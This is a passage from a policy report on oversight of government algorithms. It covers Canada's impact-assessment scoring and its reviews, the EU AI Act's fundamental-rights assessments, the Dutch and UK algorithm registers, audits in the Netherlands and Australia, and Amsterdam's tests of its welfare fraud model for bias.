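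Courts have so far played little part in enforcing PIAs. In 2008, Bamberger and Mulligan found no lawsuits challenging a PIA, and doubted that the short provisions on PIAs gave judges enough guidance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has since sued over missing PIAs for the collection of voter records and for a proposed citizenship question on the census. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2017 and 2019 that the group lacked standing, meaning it had not shown the kind of injury required to sue. An individual whose data an agency had collected might have a better chance, but would first have to learn that the system existed, and the missing PIA is often the document that would have revealed it.

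## Impact assessments for AI systems

A privacy impact assessment covers what an agency does with personal data. An AI impact assessment must also cover how often the system is wrong, whom its mistakes hurt and how those people can get a mistake corrected. Canada began requiring these assessments four years before the United States did, and it publishes the results.

### How Canada scores a system

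Canada's rules apply when technology makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. In its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision. The rules therefore cover many tools that an American agency could exempt because their output was not a principal basis for the decision.

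The staff responsible for a project answer an online questionnaire when they begin to design the system and again before they put it into use. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to a mitigation score of at most 77. The questionnaire combines the two into a current score:

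- current score = raw impact score, if the mitigation score is below 80 percent of its maximum
- current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if the mitigation score is 80 percent or more

A department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80 percent, rounded up to a whole point) to get the reduction, and it gets none of it with fewer. The current score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level. Scores up to 25 percent are Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 percent Level II (moderate), up to 75 percent Level III (high), and above 75 percent Level IV (very high).

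The level determines which safeguards the department must apply. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025 but kept the four levels.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
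| Explanation of decisions | General and published | To each client refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

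At least one qualified expert must also review any system at Level II or above, and at least two must review a system at Level IV. Systems at every level need testing, monitoring, legal advice and a way for people to challenge decisions.

### A benefits tool near a boundary

Suppose a department buys a tool that sorts applications for a disability benefit into two queues. Officers approve applications in the fast queue within days, while those in the slow queue wait months for a full review. An officer decides every case. The points below are invented, but the maximums come from the current questionnaire.

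| Area | Maximum | Tool's score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 | Applicants have disabilities and often appeal |
| System | 17 | 7 | A vendor built it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | It learned from past cases and is hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 28 | A delay can cost an applicant months of income |
| Data | 55 | 28 | It uses medical records from several sources |
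| Raw impact score | 169 | 87 | |

With 61 mitigation points, the tool gets no reduction and lands just inside Level III. Small changes to the answers move it down.

| Answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 87 | 61 | 87 | 51.5% | III |
| Milder view of the harm from delay | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| One more mitigation point | 87 | 62 | 74 | 43.8% | II |

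The milder view could come from answers that are very hard to check. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions, which include how long a decision's effects could last and how badly the system could hurt someone it wrongly overlooks. A programme manager may think of a delay that ends when the payment arrives and choose "months", but an applicant who lost a home while waiting would choose "years". The manager has to explain the choice, but a reviewer can't check it unless somebody has followed the people who waited.

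A department could earn the extra mitigation point by promising during design to train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Before launch, it reports whether it has done so. A short slide presentation would probably be enough to answer yes truthfully both times.

Staff who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On mitigation questions this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that never looked into a danger may get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. For a few of the hardest questions, such as whether the training data contain biases, staff can choose "unsure" instead and are asked to explain why.

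Consulting people outside the project earns at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could therefore consult nobody, earn 62 of the other 67 points and still get the full 15 percent reduction. Anyone who read the published answers would see this, since the form includes a question about why a department did not consult the most affected clients.

For this tool, the drop to Level II would remove the requirements for the deputy head's approval, training courses and a published description. Losing the rule that a person must make the decision would matter less because officers already do, but the department could then remove them later.

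A real case from Canada's unemployment insurance programme scored lower. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage recalculations of claims, completed on an older version of the form, gave it 30 risk points and Level I, which required neither notice nor peer review. Level I may well be right for a tool that prioritises active claims and leaves clients' inquiries to officers, but the programme's own answers produced the score that exempted it from outside checking.

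Peer review is the main defence against a wrong score. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review only for Levels II to IV, and the department picks the reviewer. Reviewers can therefore catch a Level III system scored as Level II, but may never see a system wrongly scored as Level I.

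### What Canada's reviews found

Departments were slow to use the questionnaire. Reevely (2021), in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, reported that only two tools had been through it in the first year and a half. The next official review, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five published assessments. By comparison, the federal IT agency had documented more than 300 AI projects across government in 2019–20.

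Comparing five assessments with 300 projects exaggerates the shortfall, because many of the projects were experiments or purely internal, and the rules covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy at the Secretariat, also blamed the pandemic and suggested that many institutions may not have known about the directive. The second explanation is more worrying, because a better questionnaire would not help departments that were unaware of the directive.

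Departments have published more assessments since then, including one in November 2025 for a system that assesses applications to extend study permits, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. But the assessments still don't cover all of the government's AI. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials built a first register of AI systems by combining the assessments with answers to parliamentary questions, access-to-information requests and other existing records. Some of the systems added from these other records would not have needed an assessment, so calculating a compliance rate from the register would require checking which systems make or support decisions about people.

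The third review found three main weaknesses, including the directive's limited scope. It covered only services to the public, which left out hiring and promotion inside the government, although the defence department had tried AI to help recruit executives. The directive also applied to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. Some officials took this to mean that systems with a smaller role were exempt, but the Secretariat had meant to include even software that reads text from a client's documents. An earlier draft review, which Reevely obtained, noted that the rules would not have covered the Clearview AI face-matching tool that Canadian police used, because the tool itself made no decision.

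The directive also failed to specify when departments had to publish their assessments, and some came out after the system was already running. Departments also did not have to complete peer review before launch or publish its findings. The 2023 amendments extended the directive to internal services, changed the ambiguous wording, and required departments to publish both the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch. These changes address the faults that the reviewers found, partly because departments had been trying to apply the directive.

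The Secretariat's duty to review the directive was also a burden. The directive originally required a review every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finish. Bitar and colleagues reported that the team was likely to have one or two reviews under way at any time, which left less time to tell departments about the rules and help them comply. This supports Bagley's complaint about procedure, since a requirement meant to improve oversight was taking staff time away from it. The directive now requires a review every two years.

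The questionnaire now has 106 questions, up from 85 (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Some of the new questions ask for facts that a reviewer can check, such as whether the team found differences in performance between groups of clients. The same review proposed that a senior official send the Secretariat a signed summary of how each system complies, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly digest. It also proposed that peer reviewers examine the questionnaire and its supporting documents. Departments would no longer be able to substitute a peer-reviewed journal article for this review, because a journal was unlikely to examine a system broadly enough.

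Most of the review work has focused on the directive's wording. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained to Reevely in 2021 that the government had reviewed the directive's text but not how it had functioned. Groups that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted for the third review also asked it to examine whether the existing requirements work, and to make the assessments better and easier to find.

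The government could measure part of this cheaply. Departments complete the questionnaire twice but only have to publish the second version. If they published both, anyone could count how many projects changed their data, added an appeal route or narrowed the system's role between the two. These changes would not prove that the questionnaire had an effect, since engineers revise designs for many reasons. But if many pairs differed only in verb tense, that would be strong evidence of box-checking.

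### Safeguard answers in the US inventory

American agencies do not score their systems. The public normally sees a few inventory answers about an impact assessment rather than the assessment itself. In the 2025 inventory, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information.

That figure could reflect something milder than near-total neglect. If agencies had answered each of the nine risk-management questions 80 percent of the time, and the gaps fell at random, only 13 percent of entries would have been complete (0.8^9 ≈ 0.13). Real gaps tend to cluster, so some entries probably had almost nothing in them and others lacked only one item. The share of entries without a completed impact assessment or a test before deployment would be more useful.

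Veterans Affairs answered the questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but its entries don't show whether staff had finished the assessments long before, rushed through all 90, or filled in the form with little work behind it. A completion date would help distinguish these cases, because an assessment written after launch can't have shaped the design.

NASA said its only high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but the inventory entry showed that the independent review was not complete. Both can be true if NASA had put the other safeguards in place. The entry was more informative than the statement because it gave outsiders something specific to ask about.

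A filled field proves that the agency has made a public claim. This has some value, because an auditor can ask for the evidence, and an official who signs off a false answer takes a bigger risk than one who leaves a blank. But it is the weakest kind of evidence that the requirement finds risks, since it shows at most that an assessment exists. Tests on the running system can show more, but an auditor could start with the files. An auditor who drew ten of the 90 uses at random and found sound evidence behind every one could reasonably conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about a quarter of the 90 lacked it. Checking ten files would take a few weeks and would be more informative than adding another column to the inventory.

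### Whether flawed assessments still teach something

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the American law professor Andrew Selbst, is the best-known defence of imperfect assessments. Selbst argues that an assessment might make developers think about harm early enough to change the design, and might leave a record from which regulators and the public can learn how people build these systems and what goes wrong. Selbst is pessimistic about early design changes, at least in the short term, because companies will fit the exercise to their own priorities, such as avoiding liability and making a profit. The record can still be useful when compliance is patchy, since regulators need only enough honest documents to see patterns and write better rules. Over time, Selbst thinks, assessments could also help make accountability a normal part of technical work.

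Canada offers some support for Selbst's argument, which was mainly about companies. The Secretariat learned from departments' difficulties that "recommend" was a poor choice of word, and it changed the rule. It noticed the late assessments because departments had published them. In both cases, the learning happened in a small central team whose job was to read departments' submissions. It is harder to find evidence that the programmes themselves learned, such as later assessments from the same department that name risks the earlier ones missed. People also learn little from documents that are hard to find, which was one of the complaints in the consultation.

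The main objection is that the people who build or buy a system also define its risks. They decide which groups count as affected, what counts as harm and which measure of accuracy to report. In the benefits example, the team would naturally assess the applicants in the two queues, but it might not think of people who never apply because they hear that a computer sorts the applications. The assessment would then omit these people, even though every answer on the form was true.

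*Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, compares algorithmic impact assessments with those for the environment, human rights and privacy. It warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics, but considers assessment a promising model because it combines an account of harms with a way to identify who must remedy them. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* argues that the "impacts" on a form are imperfect stand-ins for the harms people experience, so an agency can assess the impacts thoroughly without addressing the harms. It also argues that assessments draw attention to design choices and let communities point out effects that the designers overlooked.

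The objection is serious for Selbst's argument too. Incomplete records don't always mislead, but regulators will come to think a harm is rare if every record leaves it out. This happened with the company accounts, when many firms with weak controls reported that their controls were effective. Outside participation is the obvious remedy, but it counts for little in Canada's scoring, and few affected people have time to comment on a questionnaire. An easier partial remedy would be for reviewers to add one risk of their own to each assessment before they read the team's list.

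### The European Union's assessment

The EU AI Act puts the duty to assess impact on the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), so the developer does not frame the risks alone. Under Article 27, as adopted in 2024, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. Firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same.

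The Act requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. The deployer must then set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national regulator that supervises the market, but the regulator does not have to approve them before the system is used. The assessment does not produce a score, and a finding of low risk can't exempt a system, because its legal category is decided before the assessment.

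Deployers may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one from the system's provider, and may build on the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires. This saves work when two towns buy the same software for the same purpose. It also means a deployer can rely on the provider's view of the risks, and a town with different residents or fewer caseworkers could adopt an assessment that doesn't fit it. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire to simplify the assessment, which could make answers easier to compare but also to copy.

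Public bodies do not have to carry out these assessments until December 2027. *The AI Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, lists them among those the 2026 amendments affect. The closest precedent is a template that the Government of the Netherlands (2022) published for its own public bodies. It takes a team through three stages of the decision to use an algorithm and has a separate part on fundamental rights. The team is meant to discuss the questions before answering them. This is slower than filling in a scored form, but a lawyer, a caseworker and an engineer who have to agree on an answer are more likely to notice when one of them doesn't know it.

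## Publishing systems in algorithm registers

Outside Canada, most impact assessments for government AI stay in an agency's files or go to a regulator. A register publishes some of the same information, so outsiders can look for problems that a system's owners missed. This works only if the agency lists the system, the entry contains enough to make a reader suspicious, and somebody reads it and follows up. For example, if a register listed half of all harmful systems, one in five of those entries hinted at the harm, and readers followed up on one in ten of those hints, publication would expose 1 percent of the harmful systems.

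### What an entry contains and who writes it

CIBG, the agency that registers Dutch doctors and nurses, uses a model to pick out the renewal applications most likely to fall short of the legal requirements. A nurse can look the model up in the national algorithm register. The register's template has fields for what an algorithm is for, why the organisation chose it, what data it uses, how it works, who supplied it, what part staff play and how the organisation manages the risks. It also has fields for the legal basis, any impact assessments and a contact address. Some fields are optional.

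According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, the economic affairs ministry, an organisation has to list all its algorithms, rate their risk and decide which to publish before it writes any entries. The interior ministry, which runs the register, offers guidance, a support team and templates from suppliers. The templates save work but may pass on the supplier's view of the risks.

The entry gives outsiders a starting point for questions about the model. A reporter who learns that CIBG's model selects people for checks could request its test results under the freedom of information law. A nurse whose renewal has stalled could ask whether the model had flagged it, and a lawyer could ask the same question in court. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several agencies to look for welfare fraud, partly because outsiders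 could not check how it worked. Campaigners could bring that case because a law had authorised SyRI and its existence was public. Agencies adopt most software without a specific law, and a register is meant to make the existence of that software public too.

### The argument over the first city registers

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened the first city registers in September 2020. Helsinki's first entries were mainly chatbots and library tools. Amsterdam listed three systems, which checked parked cars, sorted residents' reports about public spaces and ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals.

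The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers that year in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. Residents could see where the cities used AI, how staff had checked it for bias and what people did with its output. In his view, a city should account for its AI as it does for any other public service, and a short list is a reasonable start because other cities can copy and extend it.

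Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied data systems in European welfare states, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They agreed that the registers had something to teach, but argued that a catalogue of a few systems makes AI look normal and takes it out of its political setting. They called the result "ethics theater". A city can carefully describe a fraud model in a register without asking residents whether it should score people on benefits.

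Part of this disagreement is empirical. If Floridi is right, registers should grow to include the systems people have most reason to fear, and readers should use the entries to get changes made. If Cath and Jansen are right, registers should fill with harmless tools while the contested systems come to light in other ways. The Dutch national register is now large enough to test both predictions.

### The Dutch audit of 2024

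The Netherlands set up its register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Algorithms had played a central role in selecting them, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the first broad count of AI in central government. The auditors asked 70 organisations, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, to list the AI they were using, were testing or had tested in the previous five years.

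All 70 replied, and together they reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were running experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. Most organisations that used AI had three or fewer systems in use, but the police had 23 and the employee insurance agency, UWV, had 10. Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 percent, were in the national register.

The 5 percent figure makes the gap look worse than it was, because no law required organisations to register any of the 433 systems and government policy did not expect them to register all of them. In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), Szabó, the state secretary responsible for the register, told Ergin, an opposition member of parliament, that organisations need not register an experiment that has no impact on citizens or businesses, or a system whose impact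 is mainly indirect. About two thirds of the 433 served mainly internal purposes, such as searching documents. The 120 systems in use are a fairer comparison, though some of those, such as a tool that transcribes interviews, did not need an entry either. Even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120, the register would have covered only 18 percent of them.

The auditors also asked whether anyone had weighed the risks of the 287 systems in use or under test.

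| Answer | Systems | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Unknown | 74 | 26% |

Even among the systems that organisations rated high-risk, a third had no risk assessment. Some organisations said that an experiment was at too early a stage, and several planned to assess the risks when they put the system into use. That may be sensible for a small trial, but the assessment could then come late, as many privacy assessments do. Organisations that had weighed the risks used anything from a full privacy assessment to a quick scan or a business case, and the government had no common method.

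The organisations rated 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk under the EU AI Act, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high-risk, and did not know the category of the other 42. The auditors noted that a lower rating spares an organisation most of the Act's requirements. Ewout Irrgang, the audit office's vice-president, said it was a problem that the government had to assess its own risks (Netherlands Court of Audit, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*). Three organisations rated their fingerprint-comparison systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. This doesn't prove that any of them was avoiding the rules, since they may use the systems differently. One organisation also expected to change some of its ratings once it had classified its systems properly, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Findings from the focus investigation on the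 use of AI* (2024).

Szabó told parliament that he did not share the auditors' concern, because regulators would be able to penalise organisations that misclassified a system or failed to register it. But the main duties now start only in December 2027. Until then, an organisation risks little by rating a system too low, and the rating also determines how urgently it must publish an entry.

The auditors did not check the answers, so the count of 433 may be too low. One organisation worried that suppliers were bringing in AI without its knowledge, and a few could not rule out having systems that the AI Act would soon ban. The survey also left out military and national security systems and staff's private use of chatbots. Some organisations complained that accounting for their systems took too much time, and one said the work could be paralysing for its developers. Both problems can exist at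 once if a few conscientious teams do most of the paperwork while others do none.

### Systems missing from the register

The register has grown quickly since the audit, but mostly outside central government. In an August 2025 letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) said that central organisations had agreed to register all their high-risk AI by the end of that year. It was also exploring whether to make registration compulsory. In a second letter less than three weeks later, the ministry decided against a legal duty for the time being.

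| Date in 2025 | Entries | Bodies counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 675 | All public bodies |
| July 11 | 199 | Ministries and their agencies |
| September | 1,000 | All public bodies |
| November 21 | 232 | Ministries and their agencies |

The figures for ministries come from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority that coordinates Dutch oversight of algorithms. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) compares them with the 370 systems that ministries had identified when they prepared for the AI Act. The register gained 33 central government entries between July and November. At that rate, they would reach 370 in about the middle of 2027.

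The comparison is inexact because some of the 370 may not need an entry, and the register also includes simple rule-based algorithms that are not AI. The register could therefore contain far fewer than 232 of the 370. A low count can also be complete. Schoof (2025), in *Brief van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken*, reported that the prime minister's ministry had assessed all the algorithms it used, found one with a significant impact and published it. That is acceptable if the assessments were sound, but the ministry did them itself.

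The authority also found that many municipal bodies had not registered any algorithms, and that outsiders still could not easily trace the algorithms used by some large partnerships between organisations. National policy had called for all AI with a significant impact to be in the register by the end of 2025, but the housing minister, Keijzer, planned to finish that work a year later. Keijzer warned that it needed scarce IT staff who also had to modernise old systems.

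The authority wants a legal duty soon, and notes that the government promised one in 2022. The interior ministry would rather first develop standards that auditors can check, and it asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of existing entries. The ministry's caution is reasonable, since the US Small Business Administration ignored its legal duty to publish an AI inventory for years. But the Dutch policy of persuasion has had several years to work. A duty limited to high-risk and high-impact systems would address the worst gap without requiring municipalities to describe low-risk software such as email.

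The United Kingdom has had similar trouble with its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central departments in February 2024, again only by policy. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Each record has a short plain-language summary and a longer part on the tool's owner, its data, the role of staff, appeals, and the risks and how the department reduces them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, and warned that slow progress on transparency put public trust at risk.

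Campaigners had filled some of the gap. In December 2024 the *Guardian* cited an independent count of at least 55 automated tools in British public bodies, which a small group had compiled from information requests and public documents. The official collection had nine at the time. The totals differ partly because the official rule did not bind every public body.

### Entries that leave out the risk

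Some of the systems that critics worried about are now in the Dutch register. The police have listed CATCH, which matches faces, and CAS, which predicts where crime is likely. The child protection board has listed a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend, and Utrecht has published an algorithm that analyses the backgrounds of young people suspected of drug crime or at risk of involvement in it. These entries make Floridi's optimism more plausible. The EU database will be less open, because the AI Act puts police, migration and border systems in a section that the public can't see.

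Cath and Jansen's prediction has support too. Nearly 20 percent of the entries that organisations added or changed between June and December 2025 concerned secure email or software that removes names from documents, while only 15 percent concerned the core municipal work of social services and care. The email and name-removal entries do no harm by themselves, but they raise the total that ministers cite as progress, and readers have to search past them. Figures from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken show a similar pattern, with two high-risk systems in the register, ten others with a significant impact and nine that organisations had published for other reasons.

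An entry can also describe a worrying system without disclosing what is wrong with it. The Dutch tax administration uses more than a hundred models to select tax returns and other cases for checks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined them in 2025 and found that staff had based many of the selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded their reasons. For some models, it was unclear whether a person took part in the decision. Only a small share of the models had been through a privacy assessment. An official could truthfully describe the purpose and data of such a model but say little about its risks, because nobody had studied them.

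Wrong labels can also hide risks. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports the watchdog's finding that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms. Anyone searching the register for AI would miss those systems, and their owners may overlook duties under the AI Act.

Agencies sometimes have a good reason to withhold information. A fraud team that published its exact selection criteria would help people evade them. But it could still publish how many people its model flagged in a year, how many of those flags were wrong, how the error rate differed between groups, and when the model was last tested. These facts would be much more useful to readers than an assurance that staff monitor the model for bias, and harder to copy from a supplier's template.

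### Entries that nobody reads

The interior ministry says the register was meant mainly for citizens but increasingly serves governments, regulators and researchers. It gave parliament no figures on visitors or complaints to support this, though experts have clearly used the register. The audit office checked its 433 systems against it, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit made the comparison with the ministries' 370. Both exercises showed what was missing from the register, but neither used an entry to find a fault in a system.

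Cases in which a register entry exposed a faulty system are hard to find in the Netherlands or Britain. Reporters and campaigners found the best-known faults by other means. In a 2023 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member raised a Rotterdam fraud algorithm that gave high scores to single women of another nationality who were on benefits. The member complained that parliament regularly learned of such systems through the media. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the welfare department's analysis of a model used to detect fraud in benefit claims. The analysis showed that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

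Testing has a better record than registers. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022), and Amsterdam discovered bias in its welfare model by trying it out. But the comparison is a little unfair to registers, which, like assessments, may prompt officials to fix flaws before anyone outside sees them. Reporters don't always reveal where a story began, so some stories may have started with a register, and some of the most sensitive Dutch entries are recent. The nearest thing to a success for registers is FedScoop's discovery of two diversity-screening tools in the US federal inventories, though nobody has shown that the tools made any errors.

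People affected by a system face a more basic obstacle, which is that they may not know it was used. A nurse whose renewal is late, for example, has no reason to suspect that a model was involved. The AI Act will eventually require organisations to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. An agency could do this now by including a link to the system's register entry in each decision letter. It could then count how many people opened the entry and how many then asked a question or appealed.

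## Testing the systems and auditing them from outside

Register entries and impact assessments describe a system as its owners see it. Auditors and reporters have sometimes checked these descriptions against the system itself, and a few have measured how often it was wrong and about which people. Honest answers on a form would have revealed some of the faults they found, but others could be found only by testing.

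### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit began looking into government algorithms in 2020. Virtually every ministry told the auditors that it had no complete list of its algorithms, and the government had no basic requirements for them. The auditors wrote some with officials and other experts, and published them in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). For governance, an auditor checks who is responsible for the algorithm and what the organisation has agreed with its supplier. For model and data, the auditor checks the quality of the data and whether anyone has tested the results for bias. The requirements also cover privacy and general IT controls, such as records of who can open or change the system.

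In 2022 the auditors applied this framework to nine algorithms then in use. They chose algorithms from different fields, based on their effect on people and businesses and the risk of careless use. The table is based on the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and the court's summary of the findings.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met all basic requirements | Main faults |
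|---|---|---|---|
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Yes | None |
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Yes | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Yes | None |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | No | No agreement with the supplier on who is responsible for what |
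| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | No | The same gap in the agreement; no way to verify the results; no assessment of data protection |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on Covid support for businesses | No | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | No | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | No | Weak IT controls |

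Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff could access the algorithm and its data. Someone with unnoticed access could leak people's records or corrupt the data used to make a decision.

Finding most of these faults took no technical skill. An official at the identity office could have reported that the contract did not settle who was responsible for what, and that nobody had assessed the consequences for data protection. A self-assessment form that asked about access would also have revealed the missing staff lists, provided that whoever filled it in looked for them. But the office could not check the quality of the passport algorithm's judgments, because it depended on its supplier. If the algorithm had rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often, the office might have learned of it only from complaints.

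The police forecasts show the limits of this kind of audit. The auditors found that nobody checked the forecasts for bias, but they did not determine whether the forecasts are biased. That would require comparing the forecasts with reliable data on where crime happens, which police records only partly provide.

The failure rate of two thirds is weak evidence about other government algorithms. The auditors picked these nine partly because they were risky, and even if they had picked nine at random, six failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30 to 93 percent. The auditors also judged some organisations by a framework that did not exist when those organisations adopted their algorithms. That reasonably excuses a missing document, but it is a weaker excuse for not knowing who has access to personal data, because the auditors took the access requirements from existing security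 standards.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the faults. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with that promise. The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had dropped one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

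### Missing assessments at the Australian tax office

The Dutch auditors had a technical framework, but the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) did not yet have the means to test AI systems in depth when it audited the Australian Taxation Office. For its 2025 report, it examined the tax office's procedures instead.

The tax office had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024. Its data ethics framework called for an assessment of each one, but by August 74 percent of them, about 32, had no completed assessment. The auditors also found no evidence that anyone was regularly monitoring the performance of the 14 models the tax office had deployed since July 2023.

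The 74 percent measures missing documents, and the audit doesn't show how many of the 32 models treat taxpayers unfairly. The lack of monitoring is probably the more serious finding. A model that flags doubtful expense claims may work well at launch and badly two years later, after the tax rules or people's jobs have changed. An ethics assessment from the design stage would not reveal the decline.

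The tax office had already rated two AI-related risks as above the level it would tolerate, so its managers knew that something was wrong. The auditors made seven recommendations, and the tax office agreed to all of them. Most were for more procedure, including clearer responsibilities, new policies, arrangements for evaluation, and completion of the missing assessments. This is roughly what Power would expect, since an auditor who can inspect only the controls will ask for better controls. The auditors could have tested the value of the assessments by asking whether staff had changed any of the 11 or so models that already had one.

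The auditor-general, Caralee McLiesh, presented the audit as a first step. She wrote that her office would keep auditing governance while it developed the skills to test how AI tools work in practice.

### Amsterdam's tests of its welfare model

Amsterdam tested a model for screening welfare applications, first on old cases and then on live ones. When a resident applies, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to send to investigators, who can ask for bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare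 AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to produce a risk score. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as details like postcodes that could stand in for them. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security scan, and it drew on the Court of Audit's framework. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

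The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the method was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, most of the people a model flags can be honest. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the honest ones, then 97 of the 121 people it sends to investigators have done nothing wrong. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags would have been wrong. The council did get the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age.

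In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then had to choose what to count as unfair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
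|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

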